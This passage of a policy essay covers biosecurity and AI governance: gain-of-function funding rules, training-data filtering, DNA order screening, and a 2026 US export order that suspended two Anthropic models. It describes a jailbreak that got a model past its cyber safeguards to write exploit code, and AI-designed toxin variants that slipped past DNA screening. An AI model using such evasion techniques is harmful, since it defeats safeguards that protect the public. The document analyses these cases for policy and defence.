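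International law gives this claim some support. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes. But Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons, and the convention does not explain what to do when the same paper could both serve peaceful purposes and help someone make a weapon.

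Indonesia's refusal was itself a form of coercion and put other countries at risk, including its neighbours. It was also one of the few ways a poorer country could make vaccine companies negotiate. But its main complaint was about who received vaccines, and publishing laboratory methods would not have addressed that. Selective sharing could have been fair to Indonesia if its scientists had been on the list of readers and its people had been promised a share of any vaccine. A list that included only rich countries' laboratories would have confirmed Indonesia's suspicions.

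### Review before the work begins

The NSABB also pointed out a more basic problem. Officials had not acted until the experiments were over and the papers were ready. On 29 March 2012, a day before the board's reversal, the US government issued a policy for reviewing certain risky research during the funding process and while the work was under way. In 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review. Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research because they give an organism new or stronger abilities.

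A policy issued in 2024 extended the reviews, and under it NIH would not fund the riskiest categories of work in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria or Venezuela. In May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which ended federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in such "countries of concern" and in any other country without adequate oversight. It also suspended funding for this research inside the United States until a new policy was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to produce the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

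The U.S. Government's new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, are dated 20 July 2026. They define dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or changing which species it can infect, if the result could seriously harm society.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, in any country | Banned |
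| Research that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes | Only after an independent board has checked that it does not count as dangerous gain-of-function |
| Any life-science research in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or person elsewhere abroad | Banned |
| Other life-science research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's safeguards |

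Researchers must assess their own proposals before applying. If they later find that their work may count as dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Under these rules, NIH could hardly fund Fouchier's experiment again, but the Dutch government or a private foundation could still pay for it. A funding ban is easier to justify than censorship because it leaves scientists free to speak and to look for other sponsors, but that freedom also makes the ban easier to avoid. The 2025 order tries to close part of this gap. It tells agencies to require every recipient of a life-science grant to certify that it does not take part in dangerous research abroad that breaks the order's rules, whoever pays for that research. This lets Washington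 use a grant for one project to influence others it does not fund, though only at institutions that want American money.

The ban on working with countries of concern is the hardest part to defend as a safety measure because it applies to all life-science research there, even harmless work. H7N9 emerged in China, and barring American agencies from funding flu surveillance there could delay the discovery of the next such virus.

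Scientists' reactions to the policy have been mixed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the policy's broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports that Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter regulation, thinks the policy could be either too lax or too strict in practice. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, pausing this research seems unlikely to do much to prevent pandemics.

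Agencies were supposed to publish detailed instructions within 120 days, by 17 November 2026, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the affected NIH projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

Reviewing research in advance reduces the number of dangerous papers but cannot eliminate them, because experiments sometimes have unexpected results. Van der Bruggen says that Fouchier's own team was surprised when the virus became airborne. For results like these, the 2026 policy suggests that journals consider stricter review, and it lets agencies require authors to warn publishers before submitting a paper. It does not create the controlled-access system that all 18 members of the board wanted in 2012, and it leaves in place the export controls that helped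 defeat the first attempt.

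## Withholding biological data from AI and screening orders for DNA

The dispute over the bird flu papers concerned human readers. Developers now train AI models on much of what scientists publish, and must decide whether to leave some of it out. Other safeguards control a material rather than knowledge. Many laboratories order DNA online, and the companies that make it can check each order before shipping it.

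A paper removed from a model's training data is still in the library, so removal only makes the knowledge harder to find and use. Refusing DNA orders can keep even a well-informed customer from getting the material, but only if every company refuses, because one willing supplier is enough. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call DNA synthesis a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

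### Training models without hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering training data. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), which is small by current standards.

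The filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A second program, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could separate hazardous topics from ordinary biology in the remaining documents. Because the word search required so little computing, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

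In the main phase of training, the researchers removed every document the word list caught as a precaution, 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase with more specialised text, they compared this strict approach, which removed 9.4%, with the full two-stage filter, which removed 5.0%. Much of the discarded text must have been harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They lost no measurable ability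 in unrelated subjects, though the researchers accept that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The main attraction of filtering is that it is hard to undo. Developers usually train a model on unfiltered data and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download the model can often reverse that training with little effort. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best earlier safeguards. But other people can later supply the knowledge that a developer left out.

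The experiment was also limited to one subject and small models, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from planning laboratory work. Larger models might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for improving behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas earlier attempts to filter out abusive text did not reliably make models behave better. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this did not improve on filtering alone.

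Several leading companies had said by 2025 that they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it had removed or how well the filter worked. In 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot used the method outside biology, removing cyberattack material before training its Kimi K3.1 Pro model.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released it with several partners in February 2025. It can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. The developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, from the training data. When they tested Evo 2 on proteins from human viruses, its predictions were close to random. The developers of ESM3, a model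 of proteins, also held back viral data, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026).

The drawback of omitting this data is easier to see in Evo 2 than in the language models. Evo 2 cannot help a vaccine designer forecast how a human virus will mutate, which is the kind of benefit Fouchier claimed for his research. But most of its other uses, such as judging which mutations in a breast cancer gene are harmful, do not need the omitted data.

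The developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that researchers have since used the Evo family of models to design working viruses of this type. These viruses do not infect people, and doctors hope to use such viruses against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The result suggests that the omission may have prevented researchers from designing the kinds of virus that were left out.

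### Grading data by hazard

So far, each AI developer has decided for itself which biological data to leave out. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, proposes controlling the most dangerous data at its source, using five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, with additional access rules at each level. Co-author Michael Imperiale served on the US board that reviewed the bird flu papers. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed a call to prevent misuse of biological AI, after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering.

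According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposed restrictions would cover only a narrow set of biological data, such as datasets that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. This limit is sensible because a genome alone doesn't show what each change to it does, and finding out takes many experiments. Restricting the results of those experiments could limit what a model learns about dangerous traits while leaving ordinary sequence data available to everyone.

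Human genetics provides a precedent. To protect patients' privacy, NIH has for many years released data about individuals' genomes only to researchers whose projects it approves. The system adds paperwork, but it has not stopped research in the field.

Controls on access to biological data could delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, discusses how the proposed levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome on 11 January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. Even two weeks of applications and checks could have led to many more deaths. The scheme would therefore need an automatic exception for emergencies, though nobody could withdraw the data afterwards.

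### When other countries' databases stay open

The main public databases of genetic sequences, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchange their records every day. If American officials restricted a dataset, developers could still download it from the European or Japanese database unless those operators restricted it too. China also has large archives of its own. Here again, controls are only as strong as those of the least strict country, and a country that acted alone would mostly inconvenience its own scientists.

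Restricting future data is more promising than restricting public data, which people have already copied. New measurements of how mutations affect dangerous viruses come from a limited number of well-equipped laboratories, and a few large funders pay for much of that work. If those funders agreed on common rules, the rules could cover a large share of new data without a treaty, though they could not cover a laboratory whose own government wanted the data for a weapon.

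The rules would also have to be fair to the countries where outbreaks occur, or some might withhold samples as Indonesia did. It would be better to judge applicants by their work and their institution's safeguards than by nationality.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, takes a similar approach to the models themselves. It sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. It also points out that managed access allows oversight of how people use a tool, which neither publishing a model nor banning it does. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their models on their own computers could similarly make dual-use knowledge available only to trusted users.

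### A trial with 153 novices

Withholding knowledge helps only if a lack of knowledge is what stops people. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus, without using a dangerous one. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

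Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains (*P* = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but even this gap was not statistically significant. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because much of the work depends on technique that is easier to watch than to read about.

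The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. Its designers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have reduced the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI access improved success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

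The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person might work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped to fund the trial, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over its design.

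AI models have become much stronger since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. These assessments are Anthropic's judgments of what its own models could do, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved with AI models. The 2025 result therefore offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

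For novices in 2025, a lack of practical skill was evidently a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. This favours controls on materials, which work whether or not someone has good instructions. It is less relevant to trained biologists, who already have the skill and might gain more from a specialised model. The omissions from Evo 2 and the proposed data levels mainly concern these biologists.

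### How companies screen orders

A laboratory that wants a gene sends a company its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T. Before making the DNA, the company can use software to compare the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. An order that produces a match may still be legitimate, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives and vaccine researchers often need sequences from the pathogens themselves. Staff therefore examine the match and check who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether the order fits its work. If doubts remain, the company can refuse the order and inform the authorities.

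In the United States, screening DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Private companies and institutions developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Many of the largest suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen both orders and customers.

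Suppliers' promises to screen orders have not always been enough. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from the 1918 flu virus. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers filled its orders, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members. A basic check on the customer should have stopped many of these orders, even if screening software had not flagged the DNA.

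### Which countries require screening

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that gives American screening of DNA orders its first outside verification. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening software.

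The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

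The table draws mainly on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), which compares the rules in other countries.

| Place | Status | Who must screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued, taking effect in stages | Suppliers to researchers with federal life-science funding |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
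| New Zealand | Bill, stalled in early 2026 | Would cover private suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024 | Nobody, because compliance is voluntary |
| China and India | No national screening policy | Nobody, though some large Chinese suppliers have joined the IGSC |

None of these governments yet requires every supplier to screen. The EU's proposed law would go furthest, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. But Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only their first debate on it in June 2026.

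Biosecurity experts welcomed the American policy but found gaps. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford University considers verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finds some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover machines already in use, because it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too.

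The largest gap in American screening rules is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers would benefit commercially, since a universal rule would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip the checks. The rule can still be a good one, but regulators would have to keep it affordable for small companies.

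### Suppliers that do not take part

More than 700 companies worldwide are known to supply synthetic DNA, but only 69, or about 10%, have publicly identifiable screening, according to figures that Zakaria and colleagues cite. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because large suppliers are more likely to screen and others may do so without saying so publicly. Interviews in 15 African countries found that researchers there encountered little or no screening, mostly because few governments had rules about it.

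DNA suppliers that skip screening can charge less and deliver faster than competitors that pay for it, even though screening protects everyone. Zakaria and colleagues would let suppliers start with basic checks and improve over time, because requiring the most advanced methods from the start might lead suppliers in poorer countries to give up on screening. This is reasonable, since basic checks on every order would probably protect people better than excellent checks on a few.

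Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that also helped to fund the novice trial. With 700 suppliers, 80% would still leave 140 that did not screen both. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants suppliers' practices kept secret enough that a malicious buyer could not easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The American policy partly works against this, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, which honest researchers need to comply.

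The United States could extend screening abroad without forcing any other government to act. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that it accounts for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If all American buyers had to use approved suppliers, foreign companies would have to screen orders to keep them as customers, and Mehta and Hopkins think this might reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. This requirement would be much milder than the chip controls, since a foreign company that refused would lose only its American sales. It would therefore not reach suppliers that sell only in their own countries. Even companies that wanted American customers might screen only those customers' orders, unless the rules required them to screen everyone's.

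### Repairing the screening software

AI can also make DNA screening software less effective. Proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes and functions, and AI design tools can generate new versions of a known protein. Software that looks for resemblance to known sequences may then miss a dangerous new version.

In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker tested this using a toxin. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed four companies' screening. When the three brought a paper on the result to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

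The researchers handled the discovery as software engineers handle a security flaw, telling the people who could fix it before telling the public. DNA companies, outside specialists and the makers of screening tools worked together on repairs. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in Science two years after the first test, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The repairs greatly improved detection, and the updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to function like the originals.

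These results come from computer predictions, since the team did not make the proteins to test whether they were harmful. The remaining 3% also matters because AI tools can produce new versions with very little effort. The repaired software still depends on a list of known dangers. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting entirely new dangerous proteins a significant future challenge.

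Wittmann and colleagues withheld the sensitive data from publication. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the data and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must say who they are and how they intend to use the data, and IBBIS decides which tier, if any, they may use. The journal Science accepted this arrangement, which is similar to what officials failed to set up for the bird flu papers in 2012.

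Managed access was easier this time because the team had two years to prepare instead of about three months. Most readers also needed only the conclusion, and the people who needed the details first were a small group of screening specialists, many of whom were already involved in the repairs. Such a system would be harder to run for a finding that thousands of hospitals and laboratories needed at once.

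The arrangement also gives a private organisation the power to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Zakaria and colleagues explain that IBBIS hosts its free screening software in Switzerland to avoid appearing to side with any one country. Scientists whom the US government distrusts may find a refusal from an organisation in Geneva easier to accept than one from that government.

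## The US order that cut foreigners off from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government used export law, the basis of its AI chip controls, to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models made by Anthropic in San Francisco. The models ran on Anthropic's own servers and customers sent requests to them over the internet, so Anthropic could cut customers off at any time. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government withdrew the order after 18 days.

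### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

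Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told the government. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

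Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff.

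Anthropic disabled both models that evening because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Many people also use a model indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests can come from sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that other companies have connected to the model. Anthropic may then know which company is paying but not which employee sent the request.

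### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

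He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

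| Date of letter | Who needed a licence | Who could use the models in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Every foreign person, for both models | Nobody |
| 26 June | Every foreign person for Fable 5, and those outside the approved organisations and Anthropic for Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Nobody | From 1 July, the public for Fable 5 and approved American organisations for Mythos 5 |

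Even after the order ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5 back.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. An executive order of 2 June had asked AI companies to voluntarily submit models for testing. By restricting foreigners, the government had gained leverage over how an American company released its models to Americans.

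### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. BIS, the export control bureau in his department, normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter of a product. With an "is informed" letter, it can confidentially tell a single company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

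The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence but calls a worldwide ban on those grounds unprecedented. That concern does not explain why civilians from countries such as Denmark also needed a licence.

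The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to an Indian engineer in Boston as an export to India. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. An Anthropic employee who can open the model's weights clearly receives technology, but it is much less clear that a customer who types a question and reads the answer does.

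### Whether an answer is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export, because the customer never sees its weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

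The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of this. Harvard Law Review answers that giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct its source code. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation has become a practical way to copy a model's abilities. But because distillation takes so many questions, the danger would justify limiting bulk use rather than banning all foreigners.

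*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another theory, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for something export law already covers, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because the customer certainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless answers, and did not say which controlled items they would help anyone make or use.

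Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with the hydrogen bomb article and encryption, the government backed down before the courts reached a final decision on whether the restriction was legal.

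### The case for acting first

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export lawyer's defence of the order. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious response was to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. Anthropic could restore the models within a day, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Judge Warren made a similar argument about unequal risks in 1979. It is stronger here because Anthropic could switch off every customer's access to Fable, whereas Warren's injunction could not stop other people from working out the secret.

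Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the order probably sped up the repair. But Anthropic could have trained the new classifier while the model was running, so the shutdown was necessary only if the danger was too great to tolerate for those two weeks.

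### Missing evidence and missing procedure

The Commerce Department published no evidence that the danger was that serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described the problem only verbally. The company later tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the order took little away from attackers, who could use another model.

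Anthropic had a strong financial interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first statement, it described the technique as finding a few minor, already known flaws and did not mention the attack code it acknowledged on 30 June. The tests do not show what Fable might have done with harder targets, which is presumably what worried officials. But Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department needed a better explanation for a worldwide shutdown.

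The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort those attacks then take, and how easily other people could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. A common scale would be useful, but companies have a reason to make it lenient, so the government should also score jailbreaks itself.

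Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure behind the order. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process in the 2018 act, which criteria would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether other companies' models would face the same test. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

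Clear criteria would also have protected the government from suspicion of a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. A political motive is therefore plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request. A better law could keep the speed of an "is informed" letter but make the order expire after two weeks unless officials justified it to a judge.

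### Nationality as a test of danger

A rule based on nationality excludes people for something they did not choose and that poorly predicts how they will behave. Suppose a model has 60 million foreign users and 40 million American ones, and that one in 100,000 foreigners and one in 200,000 Americans would misuse it. Blocking all the foreigners would cut off 600 of the 800 people who would misuse the model, but it would exclude about 100,000 harmless people for each misuser blocked and leave the 200 American misusers with access. Some of the 600 would regain access through an American's account.

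Defenders of such a rule can argue that a government owes more to its own citizens and has no duty to share a powerful technology with the world. That is a reasonable case for giving Americans first access to something scarce. It is less convincing when the purpose is to prevent harm, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can.

A better argument is that American police can arrest someone who misuses a model at home but often cannot reach someone abroad. But this is a reason to consider users' location rather than their citizenship. The order excluded even a French researcher in California, whom the police could easily reach, while allowing an American in Moscow, whom they could not.

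Excluding foreign staff could also make a model less safe. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order would also have affected outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The second letter partly addressed this by approving organisations together with their foreign employees. An organisation can check its staff and answer for what they do, so this was a fairer and more useful criterion than nationality. However, every organisation on the list was American.

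Semafor reported that the government also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That would have been a good reason to remove those partners, but the wider ban may have been mainly a matter of legal convenience. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) considers it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone, Americans included, and used export controls to do it. If so, foreigners were treated as the danger under American law even though they were not the real concern.

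### Reactions abroad

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European officials then had to negotiate with the White House instead of the company. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

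Other politicians treated the order as a warning about dependence on the United States. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were inadequate.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter against the order. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they called it a unilateral disarmament of Western cyber defenders and noted that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. This is a strong objection to withholding Mythos from allied agencies, which could have used it to repair their own systems. The objection is weaker for Fable,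 because its safeguards blocked much of that work.

The order probably did little immediate harm to Europe. AI Frontiers points out that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable and remained available, and that few European public services yet depended on American models. The longer-term effect on trust may be larger. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis caused by AI. The German Marshall Fund adds that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does, so customers who no longer trust American suppliers have an alternative.

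### A more selective switch

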